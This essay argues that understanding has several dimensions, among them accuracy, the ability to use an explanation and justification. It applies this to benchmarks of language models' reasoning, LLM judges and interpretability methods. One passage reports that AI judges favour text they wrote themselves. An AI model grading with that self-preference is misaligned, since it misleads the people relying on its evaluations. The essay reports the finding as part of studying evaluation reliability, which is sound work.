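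Suppose Nell knows nothing about cold helium, Owen trusts the model completely, and Priya uses it but doesn't trust the exact temperature it gives. Owen and Priya both know that helium changes when it gets cold enough, so they understand more than Nell. Asked about helium at 2.5 K, Owen wrongly says it would already have changed, while Priya says she doesn't know. If we count only what people know, Owen and Priya are tied. Ross suspects that a false belief lowers understanding only when it keeps someone from believing a truth, and Priya doesn't have the true answer here either.

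Still, Priya seems to understand helium better than Owen, because she can tell which of the model's predictions to rely on and he can't. A good way to capture this is to count her knowledge of the model's limits as one of the benefits. She knows that interactions between the particles could shift the temperature at which helium changes, which is a fact about helium as well as about the model. We could instead count wrong answers against people, but Owen's score would then depend on how many temperatures between 2.17 K and 3.3 K we asked about.

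Economists rely on the same kind of knowledge when they use the Modigliani–Miller theorem. According to the theorem, a company's value doesn't depend on how much of its funding comes from debt. This would be true in a perfect market without taxes, where everyone was rational and had the same information. Sullivan and Khalifa describe how economists compare this imaginary market with real ones to find out why debt does matter. An investor who took the theorem literally would be wrong about almost any real company, but an economist who knows where it fails can use it to look for the reasons.

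A false model can bring a person closer to the benefits of a correct explanation, but how much closer depends on what else she knows. To find out how well she understands carbon dioxide, we should ask her what happens when we heat it and also what happens when we keep it at 300 K and squeeze it very hard. According to the ideal gas law, it stays a gas at any pressure, but real carbon dioxide turns into a liquid.

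## Does a nearly correct account suffice without the ability to use it?

A student who had memorised van der Waals's equation but had no idea how to use it would also do badly on questions about heating and squeezing carbon dioxide. Her account would be closer to the truth than that of a classmate who knew only the ideal gas law, yet he might answer more questions correctly. Many philosophers think that understanding is at least partly a matter of having certain abilities. If they are right, two people can give the same account of something, word for word, and understand it to different degrees.

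### Understanding as an ability

De Regt calls a theory *intelligible* to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without calculating exactly. For example, a pendulum takes a time *T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*) to swing back and forth, where *L* is its length and *g* the strength of gravity. A clockmaker who can use this theory sees at once that a pendulum clock will lose time in a hot summer, because heat lengthens its steel rod. She needs to calculate only to find out how much time it loses, which is about five seconds a day for ten degrees of warming.

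De Regt offers this only as a sufficient condition, so theories may be intelligible in other ways too (*Understanding Scientific Understanding*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks 2003) adds that whether a theory meets the condition depends on context and can change over time.

Exact calculation is set aside because people can often get the right number out of a formula without understanding it. According to Baumberger, most novices who are almost as good as their teachers at quantitative problems fail at qualitative ones.

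According to Alison Hills, someone who understands that p is true because of q can explain p, explain similar cases, and conclude that p when they learn that q. Hills describes this as having the relationship between p and q under one's control.

Newman (2014), in *EMU and inference*, compares three audiences for the same explanation of why aeroplanes stay up: air moves faster over the curved top of the wing than under the flat bottom, so the pressure from below is greater.

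- Newman's four-year-old daughter knows what the words mean, trusts her father and can repeat what he said. If he asks her how a hang-glider stays up, she just stares at him.
- His philosophy students see how a difference in pressure can push a wing upwards, and they recognise the same principle in a hang-glider.
- Students who have taken enough physics can also work out what would happen if the wing had twice the area.

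Newman thinks the philosophy students understand the explanation, while his daughter merely knows it. To explain this difference, he models the mind as a network of if–then rules. One rule might be that if air moves faster over a wing than under it, the pressure above is lower. Another might be that if the pressure above is lower, there is an upward force. People know the explanation if their rules represent it correctly, but they understand it only if they connect the rules by the right inferences, so that one rule leads to the next. They learn to do this by generalising from examples (birds fly) and adding exceptions (penguins don't). The more connections they make, and the more important those connections are, the better they understand.

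On Wilkenfeld's account, which Kelp quotes, a person understands something if she has a mental representation of it that she could modify in small ways, for instance by correcting an error, so that she could draw good inferences about the thing or manipulate it. She doesn't need a theory or even an explanation. Wilkenfeld's account therefore fits Galileo's argument about falling bodies better than de Regt's does. Someone who follows the argument has no theory of how bodies fall, but she can find the contradiction by picturing the tied balls first as two bodies and then as one.

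### The marine elephants

Kelp objects that people can meet Wilkenfeld's conditions without learning anything. Suppose a woman makes up a detailed story in which the Indian elephant evolved from pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the Indian Ocean. She is imaginative enough to extend the story to new questions and correct small errors in it. The story doesn't seem to improve her understanding of how the elephant evolved. To support this, Kelp supposes that she is a biology professor. If the story improved her understanding, it should improve her students' understanding too, but we would be appalled if she taught it to them.

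A defender of the ability view can reply that the inferences must be good. Someone who relied on the story would look for the elephant's ancestors in the wrong place, and her skill at extending it would lead her to more false conclusions. Wilkenfeld requires inferences that are effective by the standards of the context, and biologists would not accept these inferences.

Kelp rules out this answer by allowing that the story might happen to be true. The woman would then have a correct account and be able to use it, so her conclusions about elephants would be right. The defender could accept that she understands something but add that she has no reason to believe her account. The lecture example doesn't rule this out, because a professor shouldn't teach a story she has made up, even if it turns out to be true.

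But if only accuracy and ability count, the defender must then say that she understands the elephant's evolution as well as a biologist who worked out the same history from fossils. This is as hard to accept as the same conclusion about Kelp's sect founder, whose invented beliefs happened to match a careful biologist's. The example therefore suggests that accuracy and ability together are not enough for the best understanding, though it doesn't show that abilities are unimportant.

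### The knower who never infers

Kelp's other counterexample is an all-knowing person who cannot draw inferences or make predictions. This person knows which statements follow from which, but has never derived one from another. Kelp points out that the person would have no need to, because they already know anything they could infer. If this person still understands everything, understanding can't require an ability to manipulate representations.

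Someone who thinks understanding requires abilities can use Kelp's account against this example, because Kelp also requires the knower to base some of his beliefs on others, as in the litmus case. Suppose the knower stopped believing that only acids turn litmus paper red. If he would become less sure that the liquid is an acid, he is responding to the connection between his beliefs, which is very close to being able to infer. If he would be just as sure, it is hard to see how one belief is based on the other, and his knowledge would be like that of the man who learned each fact in a different language.

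Even if Kelp can describe the knower without giving him any such ability, the example only shows that the ability is unnecessary for someone who, unlike everyone else, has nothing left to work out. If twenty things about a clock could each have been different in just one way, there are more than a million combinations to ask about. Nobody can memorise all the answers, but a clockmaker can work out many of them from a few principles.

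Wilkenfeld's later account in *Understanding as Compression* builds on this idea. Wilkenfeld admits that students who have just crammed for a logic exam might be able to recite more facts about logic than he could, including a proof of 20 or 30 steps that he has never memorised. But he can reconstruct the proof from a few rules and strategies. A student he knew in graduate school memorised an entire proof for an exam, and Wilkenfeld thinks the student would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step.

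On this account, one person understands something better than another if she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. Wilkenfeld borrows his measure of length from information theory:

length = *L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*),

where *L*(*H*) is the length of a general hypothesis *H*, and *L*(*D* | *H*) is the length of the data *D* when described with the help of that hypothesis. A thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 take a thousand digits to write out, but "it alternates, starting with 0" describes them completely. If three of the digits broke the pattern, the description would also have to list the exceptions.

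Kelp and Wilkenfeld might disagree about someone who stores every truth separately and derives none of them. Wilkenfeld would deny him much understanding because he compresses nothing. Kelp might credit him with more, although Kelp's requirement that knowledge be well connected may exclude him too. The two accounts differ less about ordinary people, because someone who can derive an answer usually also sees how the facts behind it are connected, and so tends to do well by both standards.

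Wilkenfeld's measure doesn't rank two people when one of them can generate more information but needs a longer description to do it. Dividing the amount of information by the length of the description would rank them, but it would also place someone who derived ten answers from one principle above someone who derived nineteen from two.

### Are the abilities already part of knowing an explanation?

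Khalifa once argued that accounts such as de Regt's add nothing to what philosophers already say about explanations and how people know them. In place of the skill de Regt required, he required further knowledge of anyone who understands: they must know what links the explanation to the explanandum, as well as that both are true.

Newman objects that people can know that one thing explains or implies another without being able to follow the connection. His daughter can memorise the fact that the difference in pressure keeps the aeroplane up. A logic student may know on her teacher's authority that "if A, then not B" follows from "not both A and B", but have no idea how to derive one from the other. Newman argues that inferring something is an activity, so learning more facts can't replace it.

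Khalifa, in *EMU Defended*, replies that the philosophy students do know more than Newman's daughter. They know that a difference in pressure also explains why hang-gliders stay up, and they know in more detail how it produces lift. But she could memorise these facts and would be stuck again when asked about a helicopter. The students have an advantage because they can deal with cases nobody has told them about.

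Khalifa's other, stronger reply is that he never meant to exclude abilities, because knowledge itself depends on them. To know that an explanation is correct, people need reliable ways of telling it apart from incorrect ones, such as running experiments or comparing how simple and accurate the explanations are. He proposes that the abilities involved in understanding p are "nothing over and above" those involved in knowing a correct explanation of p.

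This covers the abilities people use to judge explanations, but Hills and Newman are mainly interested in what people can do with an explanation once they have it. Philosophers of understanding discuss at least three kinds of reasoning: thinking up possible explanations, judging which is correct, and working out from an explanation what would have happened if things had been different. Someone can be good at one of these and bad at another. A statistician may design the trial that shows how a drug lowers blood pressure, yet be slow to see that a patient taking it could faint after standing up suddenly. A nurse who learned the explanation from a textbook may see this at once.

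Khalifa can answer that scientists test explanations by working out what they predict, so judging an explanation well requires some ability to use it. That is true of scientists who do the testing, but people who learn an explanation from someone they trust don't have to test it. If Kelp is right that they can still know it, then Newman's daughter knows why aeroplanes stay up, even though she can neither judge the explanation nor use it. Khalifa's later book handles her case better, because someone who only repeats an explanation falls well short of scientific knowledge of it.

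Psychological research is needed to find out how often people can do one of these kinds of reasoning but not another. Psychologists have found that people's performance on a reasoning task can depend on its subject as well as its logical form, so someone who answers what-if questions about clocks well may do badly on similar questions about drugs. Philosophers' intuitions may not be a good guide here, since many philosophers have years of training in formal logic and may not reason as other people do.

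Measuring understanding doesn't depend much on whether we call these abilities part of knowledge or an addition to it. Newman's daughter and his students can recite the same explanation, so anyone who compared only their words with the correct explanation would give them the same mark.

### Keeping both accuracy and ability

In a paper that Baumberger discusses, Wilkenfeld accepts both accuracy and intelligibility as dimensions of understanding, but argues against de Regt that intelligibility isn't enough. A sixteenth-century Ptolemaic astronomer could find his theory easier to use than Copernicus's and make better predictions with it. If only intelligibility mattered, he would have understood planetary motion better than a contemporary who correctly put the Sun at the centre. Wilkenfeld finds this implausible, but de Regt and Gijsbers are willing to accept it.

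Baumberger suggests a better test, imagining a moment when the two theories were equally easy to use and made equally good predictions. He thinks the follower of Copernicus would clearly have understood the planets better at that moment. If so, accuracy contributes to understanding even when it doesn't change what people can do with a theory.

Baumberger's own account adds a third dimension. A person understands a subject matter by means of a theory only if she is sufficiently committed to the theory, and she understands it to the degree that

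1. she grasps the theory, which means that she can use it,
2. the theory fits the facts, and
3. she is justified in her commitment to it.

Grasp ranges from being able to follow and rephrase someone else's explanation, like Newman's philosophy students, to being able to apply the theory without help, like his physics students.

To show that each dimension matters, Baumberger compares cases that differ in only one respect. Suppose two climate scientists use the same model with equal justification, but only one can tell how its results would change without running it. She understands climate change better because she has a better grasp of the model. If they grasp it equally well, but one can check how good it is while the other has to trust her colleagues, the first understands better because her commitment is better justified. To illustrate fit with the facts, he describes models that simulate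 the carbon cycle, unlike earlier models, which took the amount of greenhouse gas as given. He thinks the newer models can improve understanding even if they don't yet predict the climate any better.

Baumberger's view handles the invented history of elephants well. If the story happens to be true, the woman grasps it well and it fits the facts, but she has no justification for it, so the biologist understands better. The knower who never infers is a harder case for Baumberger. Someone who can't use a theory has no grasp of it in his sense, so he would have to deny that the knower's understanding is as good as it could be.

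Baumberger treats commitment as a condition for understanding, not as a fourth dimension of it. He discusses Wilkenfeld's case of a scientist, Richard, who develops a correct model of how a failed O-ring seal caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode. Before Richard can publish the model, a deliberate cover-up misleads him into thinking that explanations based on it are only about 30 per cent likely to be correct. Baumberger says that other people could use Richard's model to understand the explosion, but that Richard himself no longer understands it.

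Richard does not seem to understand the explosion as well as he did before. But suppose his doubts had grown slowly over a year. If commitment is only a condition of understanding, the doubts would make no difference to his understanding until they reached some threshold, and would then destroy it altogether. It seems more natural to say that he understood the explosion less and less well, which would make commitment a dimension of understanding.

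One person can have a more accurate explanation than another but be less able to use it. Suppose that Vera and Milo learn from the same clockmaker why pendulum clocks lose time in summer, so they are equally justified. Vera memorises everything the clockmaker says, including the formula. Milo remembers that heat lengthens the rod and that longer pendulums swing more slowly, but he also wrongly believes that a heavier weight makes a pendulum swing faster.

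| | Vera | Milo |
|---|---|---|
| Statements by the clockmaker that each can repeat correctly (out of 10) | 10 | 6 |
| What-if questions that each answers correctly (out of 10) | 2 | 7 |

Vera's account is closer to the correct explanation, but she can answer only the two questions whose answers the clockmaker mentioned. Most people would probably say Milo understands better, although nobody has a general rule for weighing the two scores.

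We could avoid weights by counting only the questions a person can answer. Khalifa's original proposal suggests this approach, because it concerns what people gain from an account, and Vera has gained very little. Closeness measured this way already includes ability, so Milo ranks above Vera.

But the number of correct answers doesn't reflect whether those answers are justified, so the woman with the lucky story about elephants could do as well as the biologist. It also doesn't show why people go wrong. If Vera and Milo had each answered five questions correctly, they would have the same score but need different kinds of help.

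So closeness to a correct explanation, in the sense of accuracy, can only be one dimension of how well a person understands. It is still important, because it limits what she can achieve by reasoning well. Vera has the right account and needs practice using it. Milo could practise for years and still be wrong about heavier weights, until he learns that weight makes no difference.

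## Can this measure show how well an AI system understands a phenomenon?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text, including correct explanations of many things. A model could therefore be like Vera, who could repeat the clockmaker's explanation but answer hardly any questions about it.

We could compare three things about a model with the correct explanation of why pendulum clocks lose time in summer:

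- *The explanation it gives.* We ask why the clock loses time and see how closely the answer matches.
- *Its answers to what-if questions.* For example, would the clock lose as much time if its rod were made of wood, which hardly lengthens in the heat?
- *Its internal states.* Between receiving a question and answering it, a model computes long lists of numbers. We can check whether these numbers encode what matters in the explanation, such as the length of the rod.

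### Does understanding require belief?

Khalifa (2017) holds that even minimal understanding of why p requires believing that something explains p. If language models have no beliefs, then on his account they do not understand why anything is so, however good their answers are.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. Daniel Dennett held that something has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as if it did. On his view, a model that gives consistent answers about clocks could have beliefs about clocks. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) suggests a reason for doubt, which is that people who understand language know how words go together and also have concepts of the things words describe. Believing that heat lengthens the rod presumably requires a concept of heat, which a model trained only on text may lack. *Do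 Zombies Understand?* (2024) discusses a functional definition that avoids the issue by letting us infer understanding from performance on specific tasks.

Khalifa's requirement could also be relaxed from belief to acceptance. Doyle and colleagues distinguish believing an assumption from accepting it as a premise. A model that keeps reasoning from the premise that heat lengthens the rod does something like accepting that premise, whether or not the model believes it.

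People can often agree that one model's answers are closer than another's to those of someone who understands clocks, even if they disagree about whether either model understands anything. In the same way, Strevens and Khalifa could agree that the gambler's understanding improved.

### Comparing the explanations that models give

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) compared models' explanations of 480 visual puzzles with the intended ones. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. They asked three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) to state the rule as well as produce the resulting grid.

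They then sorted the rules into those the designers intended, other rules that also fit the examples, and rules that don't fit. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stands for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

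When the models received the grids as tables of numbers, o3 produced the right grid for 76 per cent of the puzzles, slightly more than people's 73 per cent. But about 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 27 per cent of Gemini's, 19 per cent of Claude's and 7 per cent of people's. The 7 per cent figure for people is less certain, because the researchers could not classify about a fifth of the rules that people gave with correct grids.

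When given the grids as pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29 per cent. So a model's stated explanation can be better than its answers as well as worse.

An unintended rule may not show less understanding. If two rules fit all the examples, the intended one is correct only because the designer chose it. Which rule seems simpler can also depend on the vocabulary, as in Miller's weather example. Sorting shapes by colour number is odd when the input is a picture, but less odd when it is a table of numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if they worked from numbers. Their main point, that accuracy alone doesn't show humanlike abstraction, doesn't depend on this. But closeness to the intended rule partly measures how much a model resembles people. This is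 less of a problem when explaining why a clock loses time, because no designer chooses which explanation is correct.

It is also unclear whether a stated rule is the one the model used. The grid matched the stated rule in over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked, but a model could have found the answer some other way and then described a rule that fits it. The rules also vary between attempts. When each model attempted 48 puzzles three times, its three rules for a puzzle fell into the same category in only 54 to 56 per cent of the cases the researchers could compare. A single explanation is therefore a small sample of what a model might have said.

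Another way to check whether a model has the right rule is to give it more grids per puzzle. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and tried them on models that anyone can download. The most accurate, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 per cent of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent.

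If the system's chance of success had been 63 per cent on every grid, it would have solved all ten grids in only about 1 per cent of the puzzles. So it seems to have had the right rule for some puzzles. For many others, it either had a rule that works only some of the time or applied the right rule unreliably. One correct answer isn't enough to tell which of these is true for a given puzzle.

### Defining a concept and using it

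We usually test people with a few questions, too. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can reveal the mistake.

To make this precise, they define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation and *F*<sub>h</sub> the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions *S* is a good exam for people if

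for every *f* in *F*<sub>h</sub>, if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

Only people who interpret the concept correctly can pass the exam. But a model might have an interpretation outside *F*<sub>h</sub> that agrees with the correct one on every exam question but differs elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the villages that were supposedly just façades.

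Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still misclassified about 27 per cent of the examples it was shown, and it failed 40 per cent of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40 per cent of those that involved editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in it, and then recognised that the words didn't rhyme. The published figure for classification is 0.55 because the researchers double the error rate so that guessing scores 1.

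Mancoridis and colleagues think no person would give that combination of answers. That may be true of the poem, but people can repeat a definition they can't use, just as Newman's daughter could repeat an explanation. Asking for a definition is therefore a poor exam even for people. The researchers consider a similar objection and simulate longer exams, in which a model also has to classify several examples correctly. Models that passed a longer exam were only modestly more likely to answer ten further questions correctly.

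Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the same idea to grid puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They gave each model five more tasks for every puzzle:

1. Write a program that carries out the rule.
2. Decide which of five pairs of grids follow the rule.
3. Make up a new pair that follows it.
4. Repair a pair that breaks it.
5. Work backwards from a finished grid to one it could have come from.

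On 400 public puzzles, the three models named above produced the right grid 84 to 89 per cent of the time. Two others, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, did so 63 and 73 per cent of the time. But the five models passed all five tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent of these puzzles, and on 1 to 8 per cent of 50 new ones.

Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each task, independently of the others, would pass all five only about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The researchers also didn't test how often people pass all five, so the scores don't show that models understand less than people do.

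The models also often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program, which arithmetic doesn't explain. The researchers set each task in a new conversation, so the model couldn't look back at its program. It was in a similar position to the man who learned four facts about litmus paper in four languages, because it could produce the rule in one setting and fail to apply it in another.

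OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the results may not show how well the best systems now do. They are better evidence that different tests of understanding can disagree.

### Benchmarks of scientific understanding

Grid puzzles have rules but not causes, so they can't test whether a model understands why something happens in the world. In 2024, Barman, Caron, Claassen and de Regt proposed a benchmark for this in *Towards a benchmark for scientific understanding in humans and machines*. It would test whether people and AI systems can recall information, combine it into an explanation, and say how things would have been different in other circumstances. Questions about other circumstances would have distinguished Milo from Vera.

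Researchers have since built tests that cover parts of this. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) introduces WhatIf-Bench, a set of 220 open-ended what-if questions about science and technology, history and society, and combinations of these. It assesses the causal explanation behind an answer as well as the outcome, so it would catch a model that correctly said a clock with a wooden rod would keep better time but gave wood's lightness as the reason. Historical questions are harder to mark, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the printing press. Experts may agree on a plausible answer, but comparing a model's answer with theirs doesn't measure how close the model is to the truth.

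Models may also remember answers instead of working them out. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tests this by asking models for each law without giving them any data. If at least three of five attempts match the published law, the researchers conclude that the model has memorised it. A model can still understand a law it remembers, as physicists do, but stating that law correctly is no evidence that the model could have discovered it.

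### What the internal states encode

Researchers can avoid relying on what a model remembers from text by training one from scratch on something they understand completely. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict where a planet would be next almost perfectly. They wanted to know whether it had become like Kepler, who described the shape of the orbits, or like Newton, who explained them by the force

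*F* = *Gm*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*²,

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on some examples of the correct force and examined how it filled in the rest, rather than looking for the force in its internal states. A model that had already worked out something like Newton's theory should have needed few examples, but this model's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that would fit its predictions in five samples of solar systems, they found five different laws, all wrong. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples when they applied it to the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses,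 positions and velocities.

They also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the remaining force values. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, and these models can presumably state Newton's law. So the test shows that the models failed to recognise where the law applied, a limit on their understanding that asking them to state the law wouldn't reveal.

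In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) did look inside similar models, which they trained with a few changes, such as giving positions as continuous numbers instead of sorting them into thousands of bins. They searched for weighted sums of the models' internal numbers that matched either the force on the planet or the dimensions of its elliptical orbit. They report each match as an *R*², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

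| Earlier positions the model can use | Match with force | Match with the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model with a short memory encoded something like Newton's explanation, while the one with a long memory encoded something like Kepler's description. The long-memory model made better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise. So the model that predicts better isn't always the one whose internal states are closer to the correct explanation.

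We can't read these numbers as degrees of understanding. A match of 0.9 with force doesn't mean the second model had nine tenths of Newton's explanation. The sun pulls hardest on a planet when the planet is near, so anything that tracks distance will partly match the force. Every simulated sun also had the same mass, so even the first model had no chance to learn what a heavier sun would do, which is one of the first questions we would ask someone who claimed to understand gravity.

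Information in a model's internal states may also have no effect on its answers. Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B represented two puzzles more similarly if they required the same kind of operation, such as recolouring or moving objects. In the strongest result, a puzzle with the same operation was closer than one with a different operation in 73 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They point out that this is only a correlation. Testing whether the model uses this information would require changing its internal states and checking whether its answers change accordingly.

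Liu and colleagues add that this kind of search requires knowing what to look for. They could look for force because Newton had already found it. If a model had encoded a better explanation that nobody has thought of, the same search would miss it.

### Marking answers against a reference

Explanations and open-ended answers take a long time to mark by hand, so researchers often use another language model as a judge. It compares each answer with a reference explanation, much as psychologists compared students' concept networks with an expert's.

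Measuring closeness by shared words alone would work badly. Suppose the reference is "The clock loses time because heat lengthens the rod." The wrong answer "The clock loses time because heat shortens the rod" would score high because it shares eight of the nine words. A correct answer that shares none of them, such as "Warm steel expands, so each swing takes longer," would score zero. A judge that grasped the meaning would grade both answers accurately, but it would need some of the understanding we are trying to measure.

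*ScienceArena* (2026), a benchmark based on science olympiads, shows how much help an AI judge may need. The judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, receives the official solution and a detailed marking scheme. Even so, its marks agreed satisfactorily with those of olympiad medallists only after the researchers gave it the experts' reasons and added special rules for known problems, including superficially similar chemistry answers. The researchers consider it a substitute for the medallists only where an official solution and marking scheme exist.

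Under good conditions, such judges can mark as well as people. For the benchmark on scientific laws, five experts re-marked a sample of the judges' work without seeing the judges' marks. On all three kinds of decision, the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models judged whether passages from court documents were enough to justify a predicted outcome. Their agreement with a legal expert was mostly no better than fair, about 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study used only 30 documents, so even that figure is unreliable. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) concludes that a model's validity as a judge depends heavily on the task, so a judge that works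 for one kind of physics question may not work for another.

Consistent marks are not enough either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable marks that correlated only weakly with a human panel's. It also cites evidence that models favour text they wrote themselves. If a judge prefers its own style, a model from the same family could seem to understand more than a rival whose explanations are just as good.

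Even a perfect judge could underrate a correct answer if it had only one reference explanation. For example, if the reference explains a cannonball's fall only by gravitation, a correct answer about the conservation of energy may seem far from it. A possible remedy, based on Khalifa's explanatory nexus, is to give the judge all the known correct explanations and the relations between them. That would still leave out correct explanations that no expert has found.

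### What a perfect score would mean

Under Khalifa's original proposal, how a model words its explanation matters less than whether it has the benefits of knowing a correct one. Its answers to new what-if questions are the most direct evidence of those benefits.

Twenty things about the clock could each have been different, which gives about a million combinations. We pick 100 of these at random and ask a model how much time the clock would gain or lose in each. A model that could answer only 97 per cent of the million correctly would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 100 right. If it had memorised 10,000 of the answers and couldn't work out any others, it would get about one right on average. A perfect score would therefore be strong evidence that the model can work out answers about clocks, which is a large part of what the ability accounts require.

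It would be weaker evidence that the model *knows* the answers in Khalifa's sense, which requires that it could not easily have been wrong. We can test this by asking again in a new conversation, which is difficult with people because they remember the question. GPT-5.4 passed all five *PotARCin* tasks on 185 of the 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 in both. So in the second run it failed about a fifth of the puzzles it had passed in the first. Some of these failures may be because the benchmark can generate different questions each time. But if a model's success varies this much between runs, its score in a single run makes its understanding look more secure than it is.

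The 100 questions also test only the twenty things we thought of. If gravity wasn't one of them, a model could get full marks and still be unable to predict how the clock would run on the Moon. We can add that question because we know the clock would run at about 40 per cent of its normal speed, but we can't write an answer key for something nobody understands yet.

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) proposes a test that doesn't need a correct explanation for comparison. A machine passes, and so has gained scientific understanding, if it can transfer that understanding to a human expert. An expert who learned a new explanation from a machine could examine it and test it on new cases. But people can also gain understanding from a textbook, which has no understanding itself. The expert may also be wrong to think she understands, since false explanations can convince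 experts, as the phlogiston theory did.

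## Can this measure rank methods for explaining AI models?

An interpretability method takes a trained AI model and produces something from which a person could learn how the model works. The method itself, like a textbook, doesn't understand anything, so we could try to rank methods by how close they bring people to a correct explanation of the model.

### What a method produces

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses a tiny model as an example. The model reads a sequence of letters and reports, after each one, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Two of its components compute this fraction. One marks each letter with a 1 if it is an "x" and a 0 if it isn't. The other averages the marks so far. It is an *attention head*, a component that combines information from different positions in a sequence.

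| Letter | x | a | x | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average so far | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

These components and the connection between them form a *circuit*, the part of a network that carries out a particular task. Some methods only locate the circuit, while others also describe what each component does. Someone who knows where the circuit is and what its components do can answer what-if questions about the model. For example, they could predict that changing the mark for "a" to 1 would make the model report 1 after every letter.

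### Explaining the model or explaining the world

A correct explanation of a model need not explain what the model predicts. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan discusses a model that predicts medical problems such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes. Suppose a method showed that the model predicts diabetes from how many blood tests a patient has had. That would explain why the model rated a patient as high-risk, but not why she is at risk, because blood tests don't cause diabetes.

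Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world with such models is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the opacity of their inner workings. According to Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Sullivan holds that a model shows only how a phenomenon could come about until someone reduces this uncertainty. Schelling's model, for example, showed one way a city could become segregated but not why a particular city had.

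Critics reply that people who want to explain a phenomenon with a model are also limited by not knowing how the model works. Doctors need to know which features the model relies on before they can investigate whether those features have anything to do with diabetes. But no interpretability method can replace that investigation. We can therefore judge a method by how well it explains the model, as long as we don't take a good result as evidence that it also explains the disease.

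### Models with a known mechanism

The most direct way to test a method is to try it on a model whose mechanism researchers already know because they built it in. Tracr, a tool from 2023, turns short programs into transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Each step of the program corresponds to a known part of the network. But the resulting networks look quite unlike trained ones, so InterpBench retrained them to be more realistic, penalising any contribution from outside the intended circuit.

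*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes a model of this kind. Its task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. Each method ranks the model's connections by importance, and its score is the probability that a random connection from the true circuit ranks above a random one from outside it. With two connections inside the circuit and three outside, there are six pairs to compare, so a method that gets five right scores 5/6, or about 0.83. The best method in the benchmark scored 0.81, and random rankings scored 0.44.

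This score only covers where the mechanism is. To test explanations of what components do, Khan and colleagues described the roles of 163 components in 84 InterpBench models, using the original programs as a guide. They then gave AI agents the circuits and asked them to work out the roles by experiment. The agents sorted each component into one of five types and described its role. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked the descriptions as wrong, partly right or right, although each also powered one of the agents. Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two marks, and the results agreed well with human judges' marks.

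| Language model behind the agent | Correct type | Description of components (0 to 1) | Correct description of the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |
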